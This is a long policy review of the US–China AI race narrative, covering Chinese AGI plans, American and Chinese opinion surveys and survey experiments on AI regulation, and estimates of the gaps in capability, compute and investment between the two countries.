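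The case is weaker under Trump. His officials still spoke of a race but changed what winning meant. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then Trump's AI tsar, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. If officials can cite the same rivalry to withhold chips or to sell them, something else must decide which they do. Yi-Ling Liu suggests that the choice depends partly on which companies have influence with the president. Sacks and Krishnan came from technology investing, and Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. But the two officials may also have chosen careers in technology because they already held these views.

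In March 2026 executives and members of Congress met in Washington at the Hill and Valley Forum, where the Speaker of the House gave the main speech. *Washington and Silicon Valley have found their common enemy* (Munis, 2026) reports on their alliance. It is hard to say which group was persuading the other by then.

Yi-Ling Liu also has relevant interests, which she declares. The foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the main funder of Transformer, which Hashim edits, and also funds the journalism centre where Liu works. It funded CSET and RAND, which she counts among the groups that shaped Biden's policy. It also once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links to Anthropic. Because she is criticising organisations that share her funder, she is less likely to be repeating its views. But the foundation worries about global catastrophes, so an argument against racing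 may suit it.

### The race as an argument against rules

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, examines a use of the race narrative that he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that an extra month of speed does more for national security than any oversight could. Senator Ted Cruz gave a clear example in 2025 when he announced a hearing on how to beat China. He said the way to do it was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". OpenAI and Google used similar reasoning when they asked for relief from state laws.

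Abiri doesn't argue about whether there is a race. He assumes one and asks whether deregulation would help to win it, which he thinks would require three things to be true:

- **A lead lasts.** He replies that the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one, in a public ranking based on users' votes, fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025.
- **Rules slow development substantially.** He replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty, and that environmental standards did not kill the car industry but helped to create Tesla and the Chinese company BYD.
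- **Being first adds more security than haste removes.** He replies that unregulated AI will first help with cyberattacks and disinformation, then with biological weapons, and may finally escape human control.

Abiri's first reply could also support the opposite conclusion, because someone who believes that a decisive breakthrough is near will see a thin lead as a reason to hurry. Abiri also needs to claim that a lead of a few months would decide nothing, which is the point on which Aschenbrenner and his critics disagree.

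The second reply depends on an analogy between AI rules and pollution rules. Much of the research on how rules affect innovation is about pollution, as Abiri notes, and a car company that loses six months to a new standard does not fear losing the whole market. His third reply is stronger, because a dangerous model can harm the country that built it as well as its rivals, and beating China to it does not prevent that.

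Politicians and companies can also cite China as a reason to regulate AI. When Schumer launched a framework for AI laws in 2023, he warned that the Chinese Communist Party could "leap ahead" and set the rules itself. In its advice on the action plan, Anthropic asked that federal agencies be able to test any powerful model quickly. An appeal to China can make any proposal sound urgent, whether it is for more regulation or less.

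Abiri finds a narrower version of the same reasoning in Beijing. In 2018 Xi told the Politburo that China should occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies. The computer scientist Gao Wen wrote in People's Daily in 2025 that AI was a "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers". Abiri thinks this attitude helps to explain why Beijing softened its rules on generative AI in July 2023, though it kept the controls on content. He admits that his evidence is circumstantial, because Chinese officials make such decisions in private. Company lobbying and a weak economy would explain the change just as well.

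### Racial fear

Kerry McInerney, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024) that anti-Chinese racial rhetoric also shapes American talk of an AI arms race. The "Yellow Peril" was a Western belief, common around 1900, that the peoples of East Asia would overrun the West. McInerney connects it with the "clash of civilisations", the political scientist Samuel Huntington's theory that the main conflicts after the Cold War would be between cultures.

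American officials have occasionally talked about China in racial terms. In 2019 Kiron Skinner, then director of policy planning at the State Department, said that China would be the first great-power competitor the United States had faced that was "not Caucasian", although Japan had been one earlier. Aschenbrenner also pictures the conflict in racial terms when he fears biological weapons that spare only Han Chinese.

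Most of the company documents don't describe the Chinese threat in racial terms. OpenAI contrasted American AI with "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI", objecting to a party and a system of government. Americans also accused the Soviet Union of wanting to rule the world, so they don't need a racial difference to fear domination. Racial fear may still make the Chinese threat seem larger than the evidence warrants, but researchers can't tell by how much from texts alone, because China differs from the Soviet Union in many other ways.

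Suspicion of the Chinese government would harm the United States if it spread to Chinese people. According to figures Abiri cites, 47 per cent of top AI researchers in 2022 had first degrees from China, and many of them worked in American laboratories.

### What Chinese plans say about AGI

The race narrative assumes that China is trying to win, so Beijing's statements about AGI help test it. In August 2025 the government set out its most detailed AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, which did not mention AGI or superintelligence. Its aim was for industries to adopt AI, mainly to strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which spread through whole economies without belonging to a single winner.

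The 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, goes a little further, saying that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Yi-Ling Liu reads this as a sign that Beijing has not committed to any particular approach. The Politburo had already said in April 2023 that China should attach importance to developing general AI. The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, is closer to "general-purpose AI" than to the English "AGI", and does not suggest a machine that would immediately change everything.

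A government could leave a secret programme out of its published plans. But building AGI by the methods American companies use would require gathering huge numbers of chips in a few places, and Yi-Ling Liu reports no concerted move by Beijing to do that. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has yet imposed the secrecy and technology controls that surrounded nuclear weapons. The reported travel limits on leading Chinese researchers are a small step in that direction.

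Chinese writers do talk about beating the United States, usually in the contest for customers. Di Dongsheng, in *China's AI Strategy*, expects other countries to become the decisive battlegrounds between American and Chinese AI, and wants China to win influence there with open models and low prices. Di borrows the idea of "encircling the cities from the countryside" from Mao, who took rural areas first in the civil war. The robotics researcher Liu Shaoshan, in *China's AI Gambit*, proposes that China seek dominance through open-source software and technical standards. He admires how control of the internet's protocols gave the United States "a truly global mechanism of discursive control" and wants the same for China.

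These are individual scholars, not officials, but according to MERICS's *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, Beijing does treat AI as a matter of national security and wants every layer to be "independent and controllable". Hao Chen of Harvard's Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia argues that the American idea of a race hides the real competition, which is over diffusion. If he is right, Americans worried about Chinese influence should pay more attention to the prices of Chinese models in places such as Jakarta than to which country has the best model.

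### Is the race a fiction?

Ó hÉigeartaigh took the strongest position in an earlier paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, he writes that the story of a US–China contest for global dominance began as a fiction and in important ways still is one. He argues that nobody can race alone, and that almost nobody outside the West promotes the stronger versions of the story. The race to AGI that does exist is mostly between American companies. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, Ó hÉigeartaigh contrasts this race with a Chinese strategy built around long-term development.

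Some Chinese companies are plainly trying to build AGI, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said so. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's cloud conference that AGI was only a starting point and that the final goal was superintelligence. Yi-Ling Liu answers that these companies invest only a fraction of what American ones do. That gap is a reason to doubt that they will win, but it doesn't show that they aren't trying, since American controls and a lack of capital hold them back. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek publicly name the shortage of chips as the main limit on their ambitions, which he describes as ambitions "to dominate AI". That description is his own reading, and a company with more customers than its servers could handle would also complain about chips.

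Chinese researchers disagree about what AGI is and how to build it. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, doubts that larger language models will lead to AGI. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, think true AGI needs a body and must learn from the physical world. Graham Webster of Stanford finds little in Chinese discussion like the American "heroic narrative" in which one laboratory crosses a threshold and begins a new era.

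By September 2026, however, a DeepSeek engineer was describing something very like a race. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a widely shared post by Liu Shengyu, who writes the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. Liu expected AI to match him at this within a year. He wrote that if he stopped working, other companies would build the same systems and end his career anyway, so "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too."

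He also wrote that he especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. He feared that a few companies would keep the best systems for a tiny minority and leave everyone else with weak ones, and he wanted powerful AI to be open and cheap. This is a fear of domination, but by an American company, and he doesn't mention the Opium War. One engineer's blog is not Chinese policy, but it does show that the idea of a race to superhuman AI now has believers inside a leading Chinese laboratory.

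The two countries compete for customers, and companies in both are trying to build AGI, so "fiction" is too strong a word for the whole narrative. But there is still no good public evidence that the Chinese government is trying to build AGI first to gain lasting dominance. Officials in Washington rely on that claim when they treat a Chinese lead as a threat to national survival.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence that companies profit from the story doesn't settle whether the story is true. Wang would have wanted Pentagon contracts whether or not China was catching up, so his warnings are weak evidence about China. The same applies to the critics. Abiri works for a Chinese university, and Chinese engineers who say that nobody can contain AI would benefit if Washington stopped trying. The critics are also less independent of each other than their number suggests. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote one of these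 studies and co-wrote another, and he and McInerney have worked at the same Cambridge centre. Another Cambridge group, the Bennett School of Public Policy, published *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays against the idea of a contest between two superpowers.

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the fiction dangerous because it could become self-fulfilling. Samm Sacks was in Shanghai in July 2025 when Washington published its action plan, which opens with the statement that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. If Beijing does eventually start a race to superintelligence, Americans who warned of one will say they were right, and it will be very hard to tell whether their warnings helped cause the race.

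## Opinion surveys and survey experiments

American politicians who oppose AI rules often warn that such rules would let China take the lead. Most voters also want the United States to lead, but they usually favor the rules when pollsters make them choose between the two.

### Who Americans think is ahead

Few Americans think the United States leads in AI, although its models are ahead by most measurements. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a June survey of 3,488 adults, 36 per cent said China was more advanced in AI, 12 per cent said the United States was, 18 per cent said the two were about equal, and 33 per cent were not sure. Forty-three per cent said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI.

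| Group | China is more advanced | The United States is more advanced | US leadership is extremely or very important |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 36% | 12% | 43% |
| Republicans | 30% | 17% | 54% |
| Democrats | 43% | 9% | 34% |
| Men | 31% | 18% | 50% |
| Women | 41% | 7% | 36% |

Democrats and women are more likely than Republicans and men to think China is ahead, but less likely to care much whether the United States leads. If believing America was losing made people want to race, we would probably see the opposite pattern. Age matters even more than party. 56 per cent of people aged 65 and over called US leadership extremely or very important, compared with 26 per cent of those under 30.

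The impression that China is at least level with the United States in AI is older than DeepSeek. In a 2018 survey described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, 52 per cent of Americans rated Chinese AI research as above average or the best in the world, and 46 per cent said the same of American research. Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025) reports that only 15 per cent of Americans were confident their country would have the most advanced AI in ten years.

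In a 2026 poll by the London consultancy Public First, 51 per cent of Americans saw their own country as the leader, according to Futurism, compared with 12 per cent in Pew's survey. Pew's respondents could say "equal" or "not sure", and half of them did, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because about three-quarters of those people would have had to pick the United States to close the gap. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that most people in 11 of Public First's 15 countries put China ahead.

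### What Americans think of China

Americans have become friendlier to China since 2023, though most still dislike it. Silver and Clancy (2026), in *Americans’ views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years*, report that the share with a favourable view in Pew's surveys rose from 14 per cent in 2023 to 27 per cent in March 2026. Democrats (34 per cent) were almost twice as likely as Republicans (18 per cent) to view China favourably. Gallup found a similar rise, from 15 per cent in 2023 to 34 per cent in February 2026. The gap between the latest figures may arise because Gallup surveys people by telephone and Pew now does so online. Pew tried both methods in March 2020 and got 27 per cent favourable by phone and 19 per cent online.

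The share of Americans who call China an enemy depends heavily on what other answers the survey offers. When Pew offered enemy, competitor and partner in January 2026, 28 per cent chose enemy, down from 42 per cent in 2024, and 60 per cent chose competitor. Republicans aged 50 and over were the only group in which a majority (55 per cent) chose enemy, compared with 32 per cent of younger Republicans, 18 per cent of older Democrats and 10 per cent of younger Democrats.

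In March, 61 per cent of voters surveyed by Napolitan News Service (2026) called China an enemy, including 52 per cent of Democrats. In Napolitan's May survey, the share of voters calling China an enemy was 47 per cent. Over the same period, the share calling Russia an enemy fell by 17 points and the share calling Israel an ally fell by 25. A change in the question or its options seems a more likely explanation than voters changing their minds so much about three unrelated countries.

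The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations* comes closest to measuring the fear of domination. It reports that 78 per cent of Americans said China wants to play a dominant role in the world. But a dominant role is much less than rule over other countries, and plenty of Americans want one for the United States. More respondents named China's growing economic power as the greater threat (56 per cent) than named its growing military power (29 per cent), which suggests that they worry more about competition or dependence than conquest. None of these pollsters asked Americans whether they feared living under Chinese rule.

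Many Americans don't want a harder line, either. In a YouGov survey, 35 per cent wanted a closer relationship with China and 15 per cent wanted a more distant one, down from 33 per cent three years earlier.

### The lead or the rules

The polling company Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if that might give China the lead. Republicans were less keen on this than Democrats, but more Republicans supported regulation than opposed it. These voters probably still cared about China, since in March 2025 Change Research had found majorities in favour of keeping America's lead and slowing China's development.

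RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) describes a survey of 2,000 adults who rated the importance of US leadership in AI from 0 to 10. Of these, 37 per cent chose 10 and 72 per cent chose 6 or more. Their concern about a Chinese lead was almost identical, at 38 and 72 per cent. RAND asked whether the public shared the White House's view of AI as a contest the country must win, and answered with "a resounding yes". But RAND did not ask what people would give up to win. Asking only about the lead gives a misleading picture, because someone who scores leadership at 10 might score safety at 10 too.

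RAND also found that people who knew more about AI applications cared more about US leadership but were no more worried about a Chinese lead. It concluded that the worry comes from general views of China rather than from AI itself. That is plausible, but a correlation can't establish it. RAND adds that DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded app in the main US app stores in January 2025, so many Americans were willing to use Chinese AI.

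*Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, presented the case against regulation more fully than most polls do. The survey's 1,202 adult respondents read briefings and arguments from both sides, all checked by experts from each side, before giving their own opinions. The subject was AI that makes decisions about people's lives, in areas such as hiring, banking and healthcare. Between 59 and 69 per cent found the arguments against regulation convincing, including the argument that caution would hurt innovation, while between 77 and 84 per cent found the arguments in favour convincing. In the end, 79 per cent wanted such programs to pass a government test before use, including 84 per cent of Republicans and 81 per cent of Democrats.

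Biased hiring programs and harm to innovation are very different concerns from superintelligence and defeat by China. The Maryland researchers came closer to the race narrative when they asked about a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which can fire on targets without human control. Respondents read that limits on the United States and its allies could give an advantage to enemies who used such weapons. Between 60 and 64 per cent found the arguments against a treaty convincing, but 74 per cent still wanted one, with almost no difference between the parties. Support had been 81 per cent in March 2024, so it may be weakening.

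People seem to favour safety rules mostly because they distrust AI. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, describe a 2025 Gallup survey in which 60 per cent of Americans distrusted AI to make fair decisions. Among those who wanted to keep safety rules, 30 per cent trusted AI, compared with 56 per cent of those who wanted to develop it as fast as possible. Warnings about China don't make AI seem more trustworthy, which may be why they change fewer minds than politicians expect.

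### Wording, forced choices and sponsors

Most of these questions force a choice, so the result depends on which alternative the pollster offers. The AI Policy Institute, a non-profit that wants more caution in AI development, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 for its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Fifty-seven per cent preferred a ban on local data centres to data centres with no AI rules, but support for the ban fell to 38 per cent when the alternative was data centres with safety rules.

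The choice between rules and no rules is also rather easy. The institute described its "standards" option as preventing AI from being used to make biological weapons or escaping human control, and its "no regulation" option left all responsibility for illegal acts with the user. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59 to 78 per cent across eight ways of asking, and was highest for this pairing.

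Two older polls mentioned the race more directly. TIME reported one from June 2024, also by the AI Policy Institute. The other, from mid-2024 or earlier, is by America's New Majority Project, which is linked to Newt Gingrich, the Republican former House Speaker.

| Poll | Who paid | More popular option | Less popular option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIME, June 2024 | AI Policy Institute | A careful approach that keeps dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries | Going as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI | 75% of each party chose care |
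| America's New Majority Project, by mid-2024 | The project itself | Policies that limit rapid development | Policies that allow rapid development | 66% to 19% |
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project | Keeping safety and data security rules, even if AI develops more slowly | Developing AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
| Swartz, April 2026 | Change Research, with no outside client named | Stricter rules, even if China might take the lead | Avoiding such rules to protect the lead | A majority for rules |
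| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | AI Policy Institute | Mandatory safety and security standards | No regulation | 78% to 8% |

The AI Policy Institute had a reason to want these answers, as did the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations that paid for a poll in March 2026. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports that more people supported AI guardrails and copyright protection than thought it important for America to lead China in technology. This compares answers to separate questions, so it doesn't show what people would choose if they could not have both.

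But sponsors with the opposite interest got similar results. Eric Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project to help the United States compete with China in technology, and in its poll with Gallup, 80 per cent favoured keeping safety rules. The question was easy to agree with, since it didn't name China or any particular rule and asked about keeping rules rather than adding them. America's New Majority Project, which warned that limiting American AI might let China take the lead, also found that a large majority favoured limits.

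Another question in the 2024 poll in TIME was much closer to the race narrative. Only 23 per cent thought the United States should build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China and gain a decisive advantage. Half preferred to use America's advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and tests. Choosing that second option is compatible with supporting rivalry, because the United States would have to be ahead to impose limits on everyone else.

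### What happens when people hear about China

America's New Majority Project asked its question again after telling people to consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. Support for rapid development rose from 19 to 33 per cent, and support for limits fell from 66 to 50 per cent, which still left limits 17 points ahead. This is the best sign that the Chinese threat can change opinions about AI rules, but the poll wasn't an experiment. The same people answered twice, and some may have changed their answers because the pollster seemed to expect it.

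The project also found that 74 per cent of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement limiting AI. In a trust dilemma, such distrust is a reason to race. But many of these people still wanted limits at home, perhaps because they saw them as protection from American companies' products rather than a concession to Beijing.

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested messages about China in a randomised experiment in 2018, with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults, and GovAI (2019) published the results. They told everyone that, according to leading analysts, the United States and China were beginning an AI arms race. A control group read nothing else. The others read one of three short news articles:

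- **Nationalist:** the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a senior National Security Council official.
- **Risk of war:** an arms race could make a catastrophic war more likely, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- **Common humanity:** an arms race could make a catastrophic war more likely, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

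Everyone then gave an opinion on two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. On average people weakly agreed with both, and their answers to the two were almost uncorrelated (a correlation of −0.05). Of those who wanted cooperation, 29 per cent also wanted more military investment.

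The nationalist article made almost no difference. Only Musk's warning did, and GovAI reports that it lowered agreement with military investment by 27 per cent. Hawking's warning about the same danger had little effect, so the result may partly reflect the wording or Musk's reputation at the time. The control group had just read that an arms race was beginning, so comparing it with the group that read the nationalist article can't show how people react when they first hear of one.

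Zhang and Dafoe also asked about military spending and cooperation, not about safety rules for American companies. There appears to be no newer published experiment that warned a random half of its American respondents about China and then asked all of them about AI rules. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, but it was about the economic effects of AI and why the subject has not divided voters. The claim that talk of China makes Americans accept light regulation therefore depends on one before-and-after poll and an experiment from before ChatGPT.

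### Chinese respondents and elites

Chinese people are wary of the United States too. In *Threat and Opportunity*, Zeller, Sexton and Liu (2026) surveyed 2,506 Chinese adults for the Carter Center and Emory University between October 2025 and January 2026. Of the respondents, 73 per cent called the United States a threat to China's national security. Within that group, 83 per cent saw a threat over Taiwan and 80 per cent in international economics and trade, but only 31 per cent in American political values. Yet 68 per cent of all respondents said the two countries had a common interest in technological innovation.

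In 2025, Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy surveyed 2,000 people for *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025). Seventy-nine per cent said the United States was trying to contain China's development and rise. About 44 per cent rated a technological blockade of China as a high or very high threat, compared with 30 per cent for uncontrolled general AI or superintelligence. But more than 70 per cent also thought China was secure, and most expected its military and technology to get stronger, so respondents don't seem to expect another century of humiliation.

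Most Chinese respondents agreed with their government that the United States is trying to contain China and that the two countries should cooperate, but people have little reason to contradict their government in an online survey. Their views can also change quickly. The Tsinghua researchers gave some people news reports about trade between the two countries before asking them to rate the United States out of 100. The rating was 41 among people who read nothing, 35 among those who read negative reports, 48 among those who read positive reports, and 50 among those who read neutral ones.

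For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States and China, in December 2025. They asked people to choose between pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. They randomly varied whether each proposal aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or companies wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. Because these features varied independently, they could work out how much each one affected people's choices.

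Across all seven countries, people chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. This preference was strong in the United States but weaker and not statistically significant in China, although Chinese respondents were among the strongest supporters of regulating AI in general. Chinese respondents also preferred national rules to international ones, while Americans had no clear preference. The two leading AI powers were the only countries of the seven where people did not favour international rules, which weakens the hope that public pressure will produce a treaty.

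In April 2024, researchers surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, future members of the Chinese elite. According to the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, 43 per cent opposed a worldwide pause of at least six months on large AI systems and 35 per cent supported one.

Lundgren and Tallberg also compared elites with everyone else. They defined elites as people with a good education, a high income and a managerial or professional job. Both groups favoured safety over innovation, but elites did so less strongly. If officials in Washington resemble these elites, they may be keener on speed than voters are, even without pressure from companies.

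### Voters and Washington

Republicans are more hostile to China than Democrats and care more about staying ahead of it, but they support AI rules almost as much. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 77 per cent of Republicans and 82 per cent of Democrats preferred mandatory standards to no regulation. That 5-point gap is much smaller than the 30-point gap between the parties in Silver and Clancy over whether China is an enemy. These results suggest that public fear of China does not explain light regulation, because if it did, the people who fear China most should oppose AI rules.

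The timing doesn't fit either, because fear of China was falling between 2024 and 2026 while the White House moved from Biden's worries about AI safety to Trump's opposition to regulation. The change of president explains that shift much better than any change in public opinion does.

In the AI Policy Institute's 2026 poll, 72 per cent of Republicans and 61 per cent of Democrats supported controls on AI software and hardware going to adversaries. Trump allowed the H200 sales and resisted new safety rules, whereas a government that followed public fear would have combined strict controls with safety rules. Companies have asked Washington to stop states from regulating AI, but only 16 per cent of voters, and 20 per cent of Republicans, support this.

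Officials can ignore these majorities because few people base their vote on AI. A voter who chooses safety in a survey may still choose a candidate over prices or immigration, and a company that opposes a bill will lobby harder than a voter who supports it. This could change, since 74 per cent of voters in the same poll expected AI to become a more important political issue.

Public fear may still make it easier for officials to use China to justify their policies. Officials may also fear China more than voters do, in which case rivalry could drive policy without public support. Nobody seems to have published a representative survey of federal officials that asks them to choose between stricter AI rules and keeping the lead over China.

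## Measurements of the gap and of what each country is building

American companies are training ever larger models on as many chips as they can get. Chinese companies would probably be doing the same if China were racing to superintelligence. Their models are nearly as good as the American ones, but they have much less compute and money, and Beijing puts much of its effort into using AI in factories, hospitals and offices.

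| Measure | Latest comparison | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The best Chinese models are roughly four to seven months behind | Covers only models that companies have released |
| Compute | The United States will have about six times as much in 2027 | Nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies smuggle or rent |
| Private investment | The United States invests 23 times as much | Leaves out state money |
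| Use across the economy | No clear leader overall, though China installs far more industrial robots | Surveys contradict each other |

### Months behind

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, combines many tests of AI models into a single index. Every model to top the index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. These figures end around the start of 2026.

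Newer estimates compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. Since the best open models are now Chinese and the best closed ones American, this is a rough guide to the gap between the countries. Epoch AI put the open models' lag at four months in the first part of 2026. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests how well models can hack, estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The gap has broadly held since then, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in October, attacked three simulated networks about as well as an Anthropic model from June.

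Other figures make the gap look very small or very large. Stanford University's AI Index puts the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). In July 2026, the American lead seemed to shrink from months to weeks after Moonshot and Alibaba released new models, Chow reported in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (2026), published in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. But that same week the American and British governments tested the cyberattack ability of Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives its overall score as 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models. One of the tests was to turn a known software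 flaw into a working attack, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

These results could all fit a lag of several months. When models improve quickly, a few months can make a large difference to scores on a hard test and almost none on an easy one. A lag in months is therefore easier to interpret than a difference in scores, but it still depends on release dates, so a company that holds back its best model appears to have a smaller lead than it does.

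China does not lead on any of these measures. Americans who think China is ahead in AI are wrong if they mean the best models, but they may be thinking of robots.

### Compute and the Horinger data centre

Huawei does not publish how many chips it has at Horinger, its big AI site in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, estimates the number from satellite photographs. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units on each building and estimated how much heat the units could remove, which indicates how much power the computers can draw. They left out one zone because it had too few cooling towers for AI chips. In the rest of the site, blurred fan blades and parked cars suggested that three of the four finished buildings were running.

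To estimate the number of chips inside Horinger, they assumed that Huawei's chips were installed about four months after they were sold. That gave roughly 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Analysts usually convert such figures into equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. A 910C counts as about 0.76 of an H100, so Horinger has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s.

Horinger has about 7 per cent of the compute of Colossus 2, a SpaceX site in Tennessee that is the largest AI data centre in the world. Cottier and Bye give a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s for Horinger, so the share could be anywhere from 3 to 12 per cent, even if the figure for Colossus 2 is exact.

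The comparison covers one site in each country. Horinger had taken only about 11 per cent of all the 910C chips Huawei had sold, and two other Chinese sites probably match or slightly exceed it. The comparison also leaves out Nvidia chips in China and any that Chinese companies rent abroad. Converting chips to H100s accounts for their operations per second, but not for their memory, their software or the links between them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same conversion and warns against relying on operations alone. A satellite also cannot show whether a building is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

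Huawei's Horinger site is growing, but not fast enough to catch up soon. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 141,000 H100s by early 2028 and mentions an unconfirmed plan for up to 50 buildings.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, gives a better idea of the national gap. It compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute that Chinese companies can use, including what they rent. It puts the American advantage in 2027 at about sixfold, or twelvefold if Washington strictly enforces its export controls and stops allowing H200 sales to China. By 2030 the advantage could be between threefold and seventeenfold, depending on American policy and how many chips China can make.

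The gap in chip production is much wider. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* says that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output, which implies a gap of more than 200 times. Estimates of Huawei's production are evidently very uncertain, but both of these put it far below Nvidia's. The gap in compute between the two countries is smaller because Chinese companies also use many American chips.

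A shortage of memory is one reason Huawei can't simply make more chips. AI chips need a fast kind called high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it as Huawei in 2026. It expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese factories make more of it. But by then Nvidia will get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte, so even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply, it would produce only about 11 per cent as much compute as Nvidia.

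### Investment and use

The Next Web reports private investment in AI of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. These figures exaggerate the difference because they leave out state money, such as China's new $138 billion venture fund, and probably much of what big companies spend on their own data centres. Chan (2026) told a House committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that Alibaba alone plans to spend more than $53 billion over three years, or nearly $18 billion a year. Even so, the four biggest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026.

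It is much less clear which country uses AI more. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that adoption surveys give contradictory results depending on who is surveyed and what counts as adoption. It casts doubt on whether China has an advantage at all.

China does lead in some things that are easier to count. It installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, according to The Next Web, and Chan reports that one Chinese company, Unitree, made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. That year China also added over 540 gigawatts of power capacity, so electricity is unlikely to limit its data centres. But Chan considers the American companies Waymo and Tesla the leaders in self-driving cars.

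Chinese models have also overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. A download doesn't show that anyone used the model or paid for it, and American companies earn far more from their models. Still, Airbnb relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and many American start-ups build on Chinese models because they are cheap. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) points out that American data centres help these models spread. A country can therefore lead in chips and still lose customers to its rival's models.

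### Keeping up with less compute

Chinese companies are only months behind despite having so little compute. One reason, according to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), is that export controls hurt a whole industry more than any single training run. A Chinese company can often find enough chips to train one good model, but then has fewer left for experiments and for serving customers.

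Chinese developers also try to get more from each chip. Chan describes three methods. Many Chinese models consist of specialised parts and use only some of them for each word or word fragment. DeepSeek's "sparse attention" reduces the computation a model needs to process text. Quantisation stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, though too little precision makes the model worse. American companies use such methods too, and the blogger Scott Alexander thinks that Chinese models are no more efficient than American ones once all the chips are counted. Outsiders find this hard to check because companies seldom disclose everything they used.

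Open weights save developers compute in another way, because people who download a model run it on their own chips. Open weights also let Chinese companies build on each other's work.

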